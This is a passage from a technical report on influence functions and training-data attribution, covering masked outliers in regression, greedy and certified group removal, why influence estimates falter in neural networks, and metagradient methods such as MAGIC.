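Huang, Broderick and colleagues built least squares examples in which removing at most 1% of the data reverses the slope, but sorting points by estimated influence fails to find the reversal. In the simplest, 1,000 points scatter around the line y = −x and one point lies at (1,000,000, 1,000,000). Removing that point changes the slope from nearly 1 to nearly −1. Its estimated influence, calculated from the leverage formula, is about two billionths, and many ordinary points have larger estimates. The method therefore drops an ordinary point, and the refitted slope does not reverse.

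Dividing each estimate by one minus the leverage corrects the error in this example, but not in the next one, where outliers mask each other. The second example again has 1,000 points scattered around y = −x, with x near 0, and ten more scattered around (25, 15). The slope is 0.52 with all the data and −0.99 without those ten points.

A simplified version shows what goes wrong. In it, all ten outliers are exactly at (25, 15), and the main cloud has its expected slope and spread. Removing the outliers one by one has the following effect.

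| Outliers left | Slope |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 0 | −1.00 |

The ten influence estimates add up to −0.059 and the ten exact single removals to −0.065, but the true change from removing all ten points together is −1.54. In the version with noise, an outlier has roughly a one-in-ten chance of falling on the other side of the fitted line, where its estimate has the wrong sign. Sorting then selects a point from the main cloud instead, and even one remaining outlier can keep the slope positive. Huang and colleagues found that both ways of sorting selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points. Neither predicted a reversal, and refitting without the selected points did not produce one in either case.

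Choosing data to keep can fail in a similar way. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports an experiment in which small neural networks were trained on 500 to 5,000 images selected by sorting them by influence. These networks had a higher test loss than networks trained on random images, because the selected sets left out entire classes.

### Re-estimating after each removal

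One remedy is to drop only the most influential observation, refit, recompute all the estimates and repeat. Kuschnig and colleagues proposed this greedy procedure for influential groups in 2021, following older work on outliers. It suits the example with ten outliers, because each removal makes those that remain more influential. In Huang and colleagues' tests on simulated and real data, the greedy procedure that computed each single removal exactly was the only method that never failed. Hu and colleagues compared greedy selection with one-time sorting on a regression predicting the strength of concrete, a logistic regression and a small neural network. For every group size they tried, greedy selection found groups with larger effects on average.

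The amount of extra computation depends on the model. Finding 1% of 16,500 observations takes 165 rounds, which is little computation for least squares. In a model without an exact formula, computing the effect of removing each observation on its own would take about 16,500 fits per round. Influence estimates or single-example Newton steps reduce this to one fit per round, but they reintroduce their approximation errors.

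Greedy selection can also go wrong at the first step. Hu and colleagues prove that it fails when the most influential single observation doesn't belong to the most influential group. For example, a regression through the origin on ten points at (1, −1), one at (1, 9) and two at (10, 5) has a slope of 0.47. Removing (1, 9) lowers the slope to 0.43, while removing one of the points at (10, 5) lowers it only to 0.44. Greedy selection therefore removes (1, 9) first, and a second removal can then lower the slope only to 0.36. Removing both points at (10, 5) would have lowered it to −0.09.

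A third greedy removal does reverse the sign in this example, and Huang and colleagues consider that good enough. Learning that three observations out of 10,000 can overturn a result will worry a researcher about as much as learning that two can. Huang and colleagues also reproduced artificial data sets on which greedy selection fails more badly, but they found no realistic case where the version that uses exact single removals fails.

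No general theorem bounds how far greedy selection can fall short of the worst group. The usual guarantee, that it achieves at least 63% of the maximum, requires diminishing returns: an observation must add less to a larger group than to a smaller one. Masked outliers violate this condition because the last one adds the most. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) recovers the guarantee by changing the objective. Its score measures how much a group of examples, taken alone, reduces the uncertainty of a prediction, so near-duplicates add little to the score. The score doesn't show whether removing the group would raise or lower the prediction, so it can't be used to test whether a coefficient would change sign.

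Better estimates for whole groups don't solve the search problem either. Even in least squares, where the Newton step gives the exact effect of removing a group, that effect isn't the sum of the effects of removing each point alone. Sorting the points therefore can't find the group with the largest effect, and the example with ten outliers has about 3 × 10²³ groups of ten to check. Hu and colleagues suggest using the second-order Taylor estimate instead, which turns the search into a quadratic optimization problem. This estimate gives more weight to clusters of similar points. But the influence estimate for the ten outliers is too small by a factor of 26, and the second-order estimate only doubles it.

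### Certifying that no small group suffices

Showing that a result is robust requires a limit on the effect of removing any group of a given size. This limit is easy to find in a regression through the origin, because the slope has the same sign as the sum of xᵢyᵢ. In the example with 13 points, that sum is 99. The largest term is 50, so removing one point cannot reverse the sign. The two largest terms add up to 100, so removing two points can. Sorting by xᵢyᵢ instead of by influence therefore gives the smallest number of removals that reverses the sign, along with a proof.

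Removing data also changes the other coefficients, which makes the problem harder. If one fixes their values and sets the coefficient of interest to zero, the zero-gradient condition becomes linear in the weights. A linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, then finds the least total weight that one must remove. But the other coefficients' values aren't known in advance, so Moitra and Rohatgi's algorithm, as Huang and colleagues describe it, solves one linear program for each of a finite set of candidates. The number of candidates grows as P^(P/2) for P coefficients. Ignoring constant factors, that is 16 for four coefficients, 100,000 for ten and about 10¹³ for twenty.

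Freund and Hopkins pass the whole problem to a commercial solver, which divides the possible values into regions and discards those that can't contain the best solution. They found that the solver performed poorly when each weight had to be exactly 0 or 1, and recommend first solving a version that allows fractional weights, then starting the solver from its rounded solution. In all three of Huang and colleagues' simulated examples, the solver found the damaging group only when given this starting point.

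Fractional weights also make it possible to certify that no group of a given size can reverse the sign of an estimate. Every deletion is one of the allowed reweightings, so the smallest total weight whose removal reverses the sign can't exceed the smallest number of deletions that does. If an algorithm proves that this total weight is at least 14.2, then deleting any 14 observations won't reverse the sign. Refitting without a particular group and finding that the sign reverses gives an upper bound on the number of deletions needed. When the two bounds are close, they determine that number almost exactly.

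Moitra and Rohatgi, Freund and Hopkins, and, in a separate 2025 paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins developed algorithms for such lower limits. Huang and colleagues left these algorithms out of their comparison because it is hard to extract an actual group of observations from them. According to Hu and colleagues, the guarantees for the first two pairs' algorithms apply only in narrow settings, such as regressions with very few coefficients or with inputs that are all 0 or 1. A closely related problem in robust regression is NP-hard, so it is unlikely that any fast algorithm can solve every case.

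For models other than least squares, an error bound on the influence estimates could in principle serve the same purpose. Broderick and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the worst error over all groups containing at most a fraction α of the data is no more than a constant times α. They don't expect the constants to be useful in practice, and the theorem may apply only when α is smaller than 1/n, which would mean removing less than one observation.

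## A neural network retrained without one example

The regressions in the earlier sections have convex losses, so retraining them without an example leads to the same parameters wherever it starts, provided that the remaining data or a penalty determines those parameters. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies numbers by parameters, adds them up and applies a nonlinear function. This structure generally makes the loss non-convex. One can still calculate ∇fᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, but the result may have little to do with the effect of removing the example and retraining.

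### Assumptions that fail

The derivation of the influence estimate assumes that training ends at a minimum with no other minimum arbitrarily close. Large networks often have more parameters than training examples, and many parameter settings then fit the data equally well. The setting that training reaches depends on the random starting parameters and the order of the examples.

The effect of removing a training example can depend on where retraining starts, as a linear model with two coefficients shows. Suppose the model is trained on two observations, one with inputs (1, 0) and y = 1, the other with inputs (1, 1) and y = 2. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, ends at the coefficients (1, 1) and fits both observations exactly. Now remove the second observation. Starting again from (0, 0), gradient descent changes only the first coefficient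 and ends at (1, 0). Starting from the trained coefficients (1, 1), it changes nothing, because they already fit the first observation. For a test input of (0, 1), removal therefore changes the prediction by −1 if retraining starts from (0, 0) and by 0 if it starts from the trained coefficients.

The removed observation has leverage 1, so its influence estimate is 0, which is the correct derivative. With any positive weight on the second observation, training still ends at (1, 1) if it runs for long enough. The result therefore stays the same as the weight decreases, then jumps when the weight reaches zero.

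Training also usually stops before it reaches a minimum, either to save computation or because further training would make the model worse on new data. The gradients of the examples then don't sum to zero, so more training would change the model even if no example were removed.

The Hessian may not be usable either. If it has an eigenvalue of zero, it has no inverse. If it has a negative eigenvalue, the loss curves downwards along the corresponding eigenvector, and the formula moves the parameters towards a maximum in that direction instead of a minimum.

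### Tests from Iris to ImageNet

Koh and Liang had reported one encouraging result for a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. It had 2,600 parameters and was trained on a tenth of MNIST. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether the result held for other networks. Like Koh and Liang, they started retraining from the already trained parameters, which takes far less computation than starting from scratch.

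Basu and colleagues began with the Iris flower data and a network small enough that they could compute its Hessian exactly. With weight decay, a squared penalty on the network's parameters, the rank correlation between the estimates and retraining was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping, and the correlation was 0.51. Widening the network's single hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and it was also considerably lower for a network with eight layers than for a shallow one. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose with depth, and they attribute part of the decline to this increase in curvature.

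For larger networks they used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They took the test image with the highest loss, selected the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it, and retrained without each one in turn. The table gives the rank correlations, with the networks ordered roughly from shallowest to deepest.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
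|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlations fall as the networks get deeper. The effect of weight decay itself is less consistent, since three of the five networks did better without it on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from 40 retrained models and one test image, so small differences mean little.

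The correlation also depends on the choice of images. For the small convolutional network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It dropped sharply when Basu and colleagues used training images at the 30th percentile of estimated influence instead of the most influential ones. The favourable results therefore concern the training images with the largest estimated effects.

The last test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, and a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters. For two test images, the correlations over 50 removals were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues then trained the same model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything. The loss fell by 0.68 on one test image and rose by 0.07 on the other. Retraining without an image had also lasted two epochs, so the measured "removal effects" may have been largely the effect of extra training.

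### Objections to the test procedure

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation, and they attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. But on Iris they retrained only the top layer and computed gradients only for it. When the other layers stay fixed, fitting the top layer of an ordinary classifier is a convex problem, much like logistic regression, so their experiment is a weak test of whether depth harms estimates for a whole network. On larger networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they too found that the accuracy of the estimates fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

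Epifano and colleagues also object to the measurements. In one comparison, the estimated and true changes had a rank correlation of about 0.85 in two networks, but the estimates were close to the true changes in one and differed considerably from them in the other. They also tracked the test loss during retraining. It settled smoothly on Iris but jumped on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST network had left its original minimum. If so, retraining from the trained parameters doesn't isolate the local change that an influence function describes. They could not determine at what size of model or data set the procedure stops being valid.

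### Five steps from retraining to the estimate

A year earlier, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had measured where the mismatch comes from. They started with a model retrained from scratch and changed one thing at a time until they reached the influence estimate. This split the mismatch into five terms, each measured as the distance between two neighbouring models.

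The **warm-start gap** is the distance between the results of retraining from the original random parameters (a cold start) and from the trained parameters (a warm start). It is zero in a strongly convex model. In the two-coefficient example, it is the distance between (1, 0) and (1, 1).

**Proximity gap.** Adding damping γ to the Hessian's diagonal gives the same estimate as adding the penalty

(γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

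to the loss, where θˢ stands for the trained parameters. The proximity gap is the distance between warm-start retraining with and without this penalty. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero during the original training, whereas this penalty holds them near the values that training has already reached.

In a direction where the average loss has curvature c, damping multiplies the estimated shift by c/(c + γ). With γ = 0.001, the shift shrinks by 1% where c is 0.1, by half where c is 0.001 and by 99% where c is 0.00001. The damped estimate therefore leaves out most of the movement in nearly flat directions, where a network can move furthest during retraining. Bae and colleagues note that stopping gradient descent after a limited number of steps has a similar effect.

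Damping adds γ to each eigenvalue, so a negative eigenvalue becomes positive only if γ is larger than its absolute value. If the sum is close to zero, the estimate becomes very large. Bae and colleagues therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the usual losses, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

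**Non-convergence gap.** Suppose a model is learning the mean of 100 numbers. The mean is 2, but training stops early at θ = 1. One of the numbers is 12. Training further without it raises θ to 1.90, the mean of the others, so removing it appears to have an effect of +0.90. But training further with all the numbers would have raised θ to 2, so removing the 12 lowers the final value by 0.10. The influence estimate at the stopping point is (1 − 12)/100 = −0.11, which is close to the true effect of −0.10 and opposite in sign to the apparent one.

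Bae and colleagues remove the effect of extra training by replacing the training loss with a similar function that θˢ already minimizes. The non-convergence gap is the distance between the solutions before and after this replacement, with the proximity penalty applied in both cases.

**Linearization error** comes from going from an infinitesimal to a finite change in weight. Bae and colleagues approximate the remaining problem around θˢ, making the outputs linear in the parameters and the loss quadratic in the outputs, with the removed example contributing only its gradient. The solution to this approximate problem is the damped influence estimate.

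**Solver error** is the difference between the exact H⁻¹g and the iterative approximation that practical methods compute for large networks. Bae and colleagues used LiSSA, which sums a truncated series of Hessian-vector products.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The model that stands just before linearization is the solution of a finite problem, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For a removed example z, it is the set of parameters that minimizes

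(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ) − (1/n) ℓ_z(θ) + (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The sum runs over all n training examples. If yᵢ is the network's output for example i at θ, yᵢˢ is its output at θˢ, and L is the loss as a function of the output, then

Dᵢ(θ) = L(yᵢ) − L(yᵢˢ) − ∇L(yᵢˢ)ᵀ(yᵢ − yᵢˢ).

This quantity, a Bregman divergence, is the height of the loss above its tangent at the original output. It is zero when the output hasn't changed and never negative if L is convex. The first term of the objective therefore discourages changes to the predictions on the training data, and θˢ minimizes that term even if training stopped early. With the squared error loss used in this report, Dᵢ is half the squared change in the output. In classification, it has the same effect as training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the true labels.

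The second term subtracts the loss of the removed example, pushing the model to fit it less well. The third is the proximity penalty. Together, the terms define how this particular model changes when one removes the example's whole contribution to the loss while penalizing changes to the model's training predictions and parameters.

Without damping, the solution for the 100 numbers is a shift of (1 − 12)/99 = −0.111, and the influence estimate is −0.11. For any linear model trained to its minimum without a penalty, the PBRF without damping is the same as ordinary removal. The gradients sum to zero, so the tangents in the Dᵢ terms cancel, leaving the original loss minus the loss of the removed example.

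### The size of each term

For each network, Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. They measured each term as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data. The table includes an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct its input, and a transformer, a type of network common in language models. The multilayer perceptrons are plain networks with two hidden layers.

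| Model | Data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Cancer, Diabetes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Multilayer perceptron | A tenth of MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Multilayer perceptron | A tenth of FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
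| Autoencoder | MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| LeNet | A tenth of MNIST | 7.434 | 5.393 | 3.748 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| AlexNet | A tenth of MNIST | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13 | A tenth of MNIST | 7.389 | 4.872 | 8.601 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-20 | A tenth of MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer | Penn Treebank text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

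The networks' outputs differ in number and scale, so the sizes can be compared within a row but not between rows. Almost none of the measured mismatch from removing one example came from linearization. The linearization error was at most 0.001 for every network except the transformer, including four convolutional networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. For the transformer it was 5.0, about 3% of the sum of the five terms. That share is approximate because distances in different directions can partly cancel, which makes the sum only an upper limit on the total mismatch.

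This result depends on how the decomposition classifies errors. Bae and colleagues measure linearization error within the PBRF, which holds the model near its current parameters and predictions. In the two-coefficient example, the response jumps when the weight goes from very small to zero, but the decomposition would count this jump as a warm-start gap. A small linearization error therefore doesn't mean that the retrained model responds linearly to the example's weight.

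In a multilayer perceptron trained on MNIST, more epochs reduced the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay reduced all five terms. Wider networks had a smaller linearization error, but depth had no strong effect, unlike in the tests by Basu and colleagues. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but increased the proximity gap, so raising it can bring the estimate closer to the PBRF while moving the PBRF further from the result of retraining.

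### A different question or a wrong answer

Small distances alone don't show that the estimates are informative, because removing one example may hardly move the PBRF away from the trained model. The correlation between the estimated changes in test loss and the changes from each kind of retraining is a better test. Bae and colleagues measured it for the networks trained on a tenth of MNIST.

| Network | Rank correlation with cold start | With warm start | With PBRF |
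|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, unrelated numbers can easily correlate at 0.3 or 0.4, so the estimates had no detectable relation to retraining from scratch. The warm-start figures for LeNet and the ResNets are also lower than those of Basu and colleagues, probably in part because Bae and colleagues removed random examples rather than the ones with the largest estimated influence.

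Bae and colleagues conclude that influence estimates approximate the PBRF well, rather than the result of retraining, and that the PBRF is often the relevant quantity. For example, finding labelling errors doesn't require knowing what retraining would have produced. They assigned random labels to a tenth of the training images in a subset of MNIST, then ranked the images by the PBRF's effect on each image's own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, and ranking by influence estimates worked about as well.

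On the other reading, the method fails at its stated purpose. Basu and colleagues say influence functions are appealing because they can show what a model would have done without certain data. Someone who must delete a person's data, or who pays contributors according to their effect on the final model, needs to know about the retrained model. Agreement with the PBRF doesn't help them, because the influence estimate is by construction a linear approximation to the PBRF. The agreement shows that the linear approximation and the solver are accurate for this problem, but the choice of problem still needs a separate justification.

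In an intermediate experiment, Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the same parameters, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference. For multilayer perceptrons on four data sets, the Pearson correlation between this difference and the influence estimates was between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for a single warm start. Subtracting the effect of extra training recovers much of the agreement without the PBRF's special objective. But the method still describes how an existing model changes, and anyone interested in training from scratch also has to consider how much training runs vary.

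### Noise between training runs

Two networks trained on the same data differ if they start from different random parameters or see the examples in a different order. A number called the seed determines these random choices. If a new seed changes a prediction more than removing an example does, retraining once is not enough to measure the example's effect.

This noise can hide accurate predictions. Suppose the true effects of removing different examples have a standard deviation one tenth of the standard deviation between seeds. If someone retrains once for each example with a new seed, even perfect predictions of the true effects will have a correlation of only about 0.10 with the results. Averaging 100 seeds per example raises this to 0.71, and averaging 1,000 raises it to 0.95. A correlation near zero from single runs could therefore come from either excellent or useless estimates of the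 average effect.

Using the same seed for both runs doesn't solve the problem. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) explain that training can be chaotic, so a tiny early change may lead to a completely different region of parameter space. With a fixed batch size, removing one example can also shift the step at which later examples appear. Bae and colleagues kept the same starting parameters and batch order for the original training period of their cold starts, but the warm-start gap was still large.

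### Predicting a distribution of trained models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat a trained model as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the training data. The removal effect is the change in this distribution, or in the distribution of some quantity f, such as a test prediction. One can measure the change in the mean or variance, or a distance between the distributions with and without the example. To predict the distribution after removal, one trains several models on all the data and shifts each by its own influence estimate.

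The choice of measure affects which examples look important. In a small regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, an effect that averages alone don't show.

In a leave-one-out test, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found almost no correlation between predicted and actual outcomes for individual runs, but a clear correlation when both were averaged over many seeds. They conclude that removing a single example has a real effect that noise usually hides. But the predictions came from exact derivatives of each training run, not from influence functions, so the result supports influence functions only as far as they agree with those derivatives.

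Averaging over seeds also helped in a practical task. The researchers used influence functions to choose 5,000 CIFAR-10 images whose removal should most improve an image classifier. Choosing images by their average estimated effect over ten models raised test accuracy more, on average, than choosing separately for each seed.

Their first main theorem concerns agreement between the two kinds of derivative. As training continues, the derivative of the current parameters with respect to an example's weight follows its own update rule. Leaving out the randomness of batches, a training step of size η changes this derivative, r, to

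r − η(H̄r − gᵢ),

where r is the response to taking weight away and H̄ is the Hessian of the average loss. The rule stops changing r when H̄r = gᵢ, which is the influence formula before division by n. Where the curvature is positive, r approaches the value that the formula gives. Where it is zero, r can retain a component that depends on the history of the run, and where it is negative, r grows without limit.

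The theorem makes this precise for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch of examples at each step. It applies to runs that converge to a local minimum, so the loss need not be convex or have only one minimum. With probability 1, the derivative approaches the influence formula, computed with an inverse that ignores the flat directions, plus a component in those directions. The conditions include smooth losses, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and sufficiently fast convergence near the minima. The example's gradient at a minimum must also have no component in the flat directions. In an experiment on the concrete data, the correlation between the two derivatives' predictions reached about 0.9 late in training.

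A second theorem replaces the training process with a Boltzmann distribution, in which a model's probability is proportional to exp(−β × loss). As β grows, nearly all the probability concentrates at the global minima. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, in this limit, moving every model by its influence function matches the distribution for a slightly changed example weight at least as well as any other smooth shift. They measure the match by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This theorem doesn't require convexity either, but it assumes that the removed example has the same loss at every global minimum.

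That assumption excludes an effect that could matter in practice. Suppose half of all training runs end at a minimum where the prediction is 0 and half at one where it is 10. If removing an example raises the share of runs that reach the second minimum to 51%, the average prediction rises by 0.1, even if neither minimum moves. An influence estimate describes only how each minimum moves, so averaging it over any number of seeds would still give zero.

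Both theorems also concern derivatives or sufficiently small changes in weight. Neither guarantees that removing an example entirely is a small enough change, and in the two-coefficient example it isn't.

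## Differentiating through a whole training run

With fixed starting parameters, a fixed order of training examples, and deterministic computation, the same example weights always produce the same model. Retraining with one example's weight set to 0 then shows how removing that example changes the model, without the noise of new random seeds. The example keeps its place in the batch, so later examples still appear at the same steps. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) call predicting such effects single-model attribution.

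Their method computes the influence estimate by differentiating through the training run. It uses no inverse Hessian and doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. If the estimate disagrees with retraining, the only possible causes are linearization error and numerical error from the limited precision of computer arithmetic. For a neural network, as for least squares, we then know the exact slope at full weight, and the only question is how far from full weight a linear extrapolation stays accurate.

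### A chain of updates

Write s_t for the state of training after t steps. It contains the parameters and anything else that the optimizer, the rule for updating them, carries from one step to the next. Plain gradient descent carries nothing else. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, also keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. One training step is then

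s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, g_t), where g_t = Σ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ(s_t).

The sum runs over the examples in that step's batch, and h_t is the update rule. After T steps, the measured quantity f depends only on the final state s_T.

Changing an example's weight alters every step that uses the example, and each alteration affects all the later steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, introduced an algorithm called REPLAY that adds up these effects. It works backwards from the end of training:

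1. Compute Δ, the gradient of f with respect to the final state.
2. Go back one step. Multiply Δ by the derivative of that step's update with respect to each example weight, which gives the step's contribution to each example's score.
3. Multiply Δ by the derivative of the same update with respect to the state before it. The result is the new Δ, the sensitivity of f to that earlier state.
4. Repeat 2 and 3 back to the start of training, then add up each example's contributions.

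The total for example i, βᵢ, is the derivative of f with respect to wᵢ when every weight is 1. Engstrom and colleagues call a derivative taken through all of training a metagradient. Removing an example lowers its weight by 1, so the estimated effect on f of removing a group is minus the sum of its members' β values. One backward pass therefore gives a prediction for every subset of the training data.

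Two steps of gradient descent can be done by hand. Suppose the data are the numbers 1 and 3, each with loss ½(θ − x)². Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.25 and uses both numbers at each step. The parameter moves from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5, short of the minimum at 2. Let f be the final θ, so Δ starts at 1.

At the second step, the number 3 contributes 0.25 × (3 − 1) = 0.5 and the number 1 contributes nothing, because θ is already 1. Each step multiplies any earlier shift in θ by 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so Δ falls to 0.5. At the first step, the number 3 contributes 0.25 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.375 and the number 1 contributes 0.25 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.125. Adding the contributions from both steps gives scores of 0.875 for the number 3 and 0.125 for the number 1.

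| Number removed | H⁻¹g at the stopping point | Estimate from the training run | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.25 | −0.125 | −0.188 |
| 3 | −0.75 | −0.875 | −1.063 |

The usual formula, H⁻¹g, gives the wrong sign for the number 1. In a fully trained model, removing the 1 would raise the mean from 2 to 3. But in this short run, the 1 has only helped pull θ up from 0, so removing it lowers the result. Differentiating the run gives the correct sign, but both of its estimates are too small, entirely because of linearization error.

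An exact derivative doesn't repair the earlier example with two coefficients, where the prediction jumps only when the weight reaches zero.

### Memory and computation

The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order. Standard automatic differentiation stores every intermediate result, which would take terabytes even for a small network trained on MNIST. Storing only the state after each step takes less space, but still too much for a large model. REPLAY saves a few states and recovers the others by rerunning training from the nearest saved one, which works because training is deterministic. It divides the run into segments, then divides each segment again, so the number of stored states and the number of reruns both grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

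Ilyas and Engstrom say that, in practice, differentiating through training takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one GPU for a CIFAR-10 classifier. That covers all the training examples but only one test example. Each further test example needs another backward pass.

### Smoothness in the example weights

An exact slope helps predict the effect of removing an example only if the slope barely changes as the example's weight falls. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth in the example weights, meaning that a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the slope. In a smooth run, changing a weight by 0.02 has about twice the effect of changing it by 0.01.

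Suppose that lowering an example's weight from 1 to 1 − t changes f by

q(t) = −t + 0.05 sin(100t).

This curve stays within 0.05 of the straight line −t, and full removal changes f by −1.03. But the slope at t = 0 is −1 + 5 = +4, so the influence estimate is +4, which has the wrong sign and is about four times the right size. The derivative is correct, so more accurate arithmetic would not help. The estimate is wrong because the derivative describes only the start of the first ripple.

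Engstrom and colleagues measure roughness by training three times, with the weights moved by 0, h and 2h in some direction. They compute the slope between each pair of neighbouring results and divide the difference between the two slopes by h. For the rippling curve with h = 0.01, the slopes are 3.2 and −0.7, so the roughness is about 390. A straight line gives 0. Because this test doesn't use the metagradient, it distinguishes a jagged response from a mistake in computing the derivative.

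They found that standard training routines often produce infinite or unhelpful metagradients. One cause is that Adam divides by the square root of the average squared gradient, and the square root is infinitely steep at zero. Adding a small constant inside the root fixes this. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that a few hundred ordinary training steps before the differentiated run are enough to make it smooth, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data in those steps. Researchers therefore often apply the method to a modified training procedure instead of a standard one.

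### Predictions compared with retraining

The usual test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers remove many random subsets of the same size and retrain the model without each one. For each test example, they compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, then average these correlations.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets containing 1% of the training data. For ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on roughly 300,000 instructions and responses. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close in size to the actual losses, while the earlier methods' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

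The earlier methods were TRAK, which replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, and EK-FAC, which approximates the inverse curvature in the influence formula. Ilyas and Engstrom note that such methods aim to predict how newly trained models behave on average. A single run can respond differently from the average, so part of the gap may come from predicting a single run instead of the average.

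MAGIC's LDS fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%. They attribute the drop to curvature in the response to the weights. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures from 300 retrained models.

| Model | LDS with 1% removed | LDS with 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 0.909 | 0.778 |
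| Language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The language model started from a pretrained checkpoint and took only 256 steps at a low learning rate, so removing 5% of its data kept it in the range where the response is nearly linear. The image classifier took 2,000 steps from random parameters. Its lower score at 5% can't be fully explained by predictions that all fall short by the same proportion, as they do for the mean of ten numbers, because that would leave the ranking unchanged.

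MAGIC uses the exact slope, so no other linear prediction can be more accurate for very small changes in weight. For larger removals, a different line, such as one fitted to retrained models, may be more accurate.

Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed for many test examples. One backward pass can differentiate any weighted sum of test losses, so they estimated each test example's scores from a limited number of these sums. With 100 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 images, their best method for predicting retraining had an LDS of 0.45 at 1% removal, half its LDS with 500 separate passes.

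### What random removals leave untested

The LDS is a rank correlation, so it doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size. Choi and colleagues therefore report R² as well.

Random subsets are also an easier test than chosen ones, as they are for regression coefficients. If 50,000 training images have normally distributed scores, the predicted change from removing the highest-scoring 1% is about 60 times as large as from removing a typical random 1%. MAGIC's high LDS values come from random subsets, so they don't show that the linear approximation stays accurate for changes that large.

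They also don't show that the estimate is right for every image. At 1% removal, any given image is missing from only about three of 300 subsets, so an error in the score of one unusual image hardly affects the result. Images removed at random are also almost never a group of similar images, which can mask one another's effects.

Another problem with averaging the LDS over test examples is that every example counts equally, however much the training data affect it. In Chen and colleagues' image experiment, the overall size of the scores varied between test images by more than eight orders of magnitude. One of their approximations had an error of 0.45% when they pooled the scores for all the images, but an average error of 45% when they measured each image separately. It reproduced the scores well for the most affected images but poorly for the rest. The exact scores did well throughout, with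 an LDS of 0.88 for the least affected quarter of the images and 0.92 for the most affected.

### Errors that grow along the run

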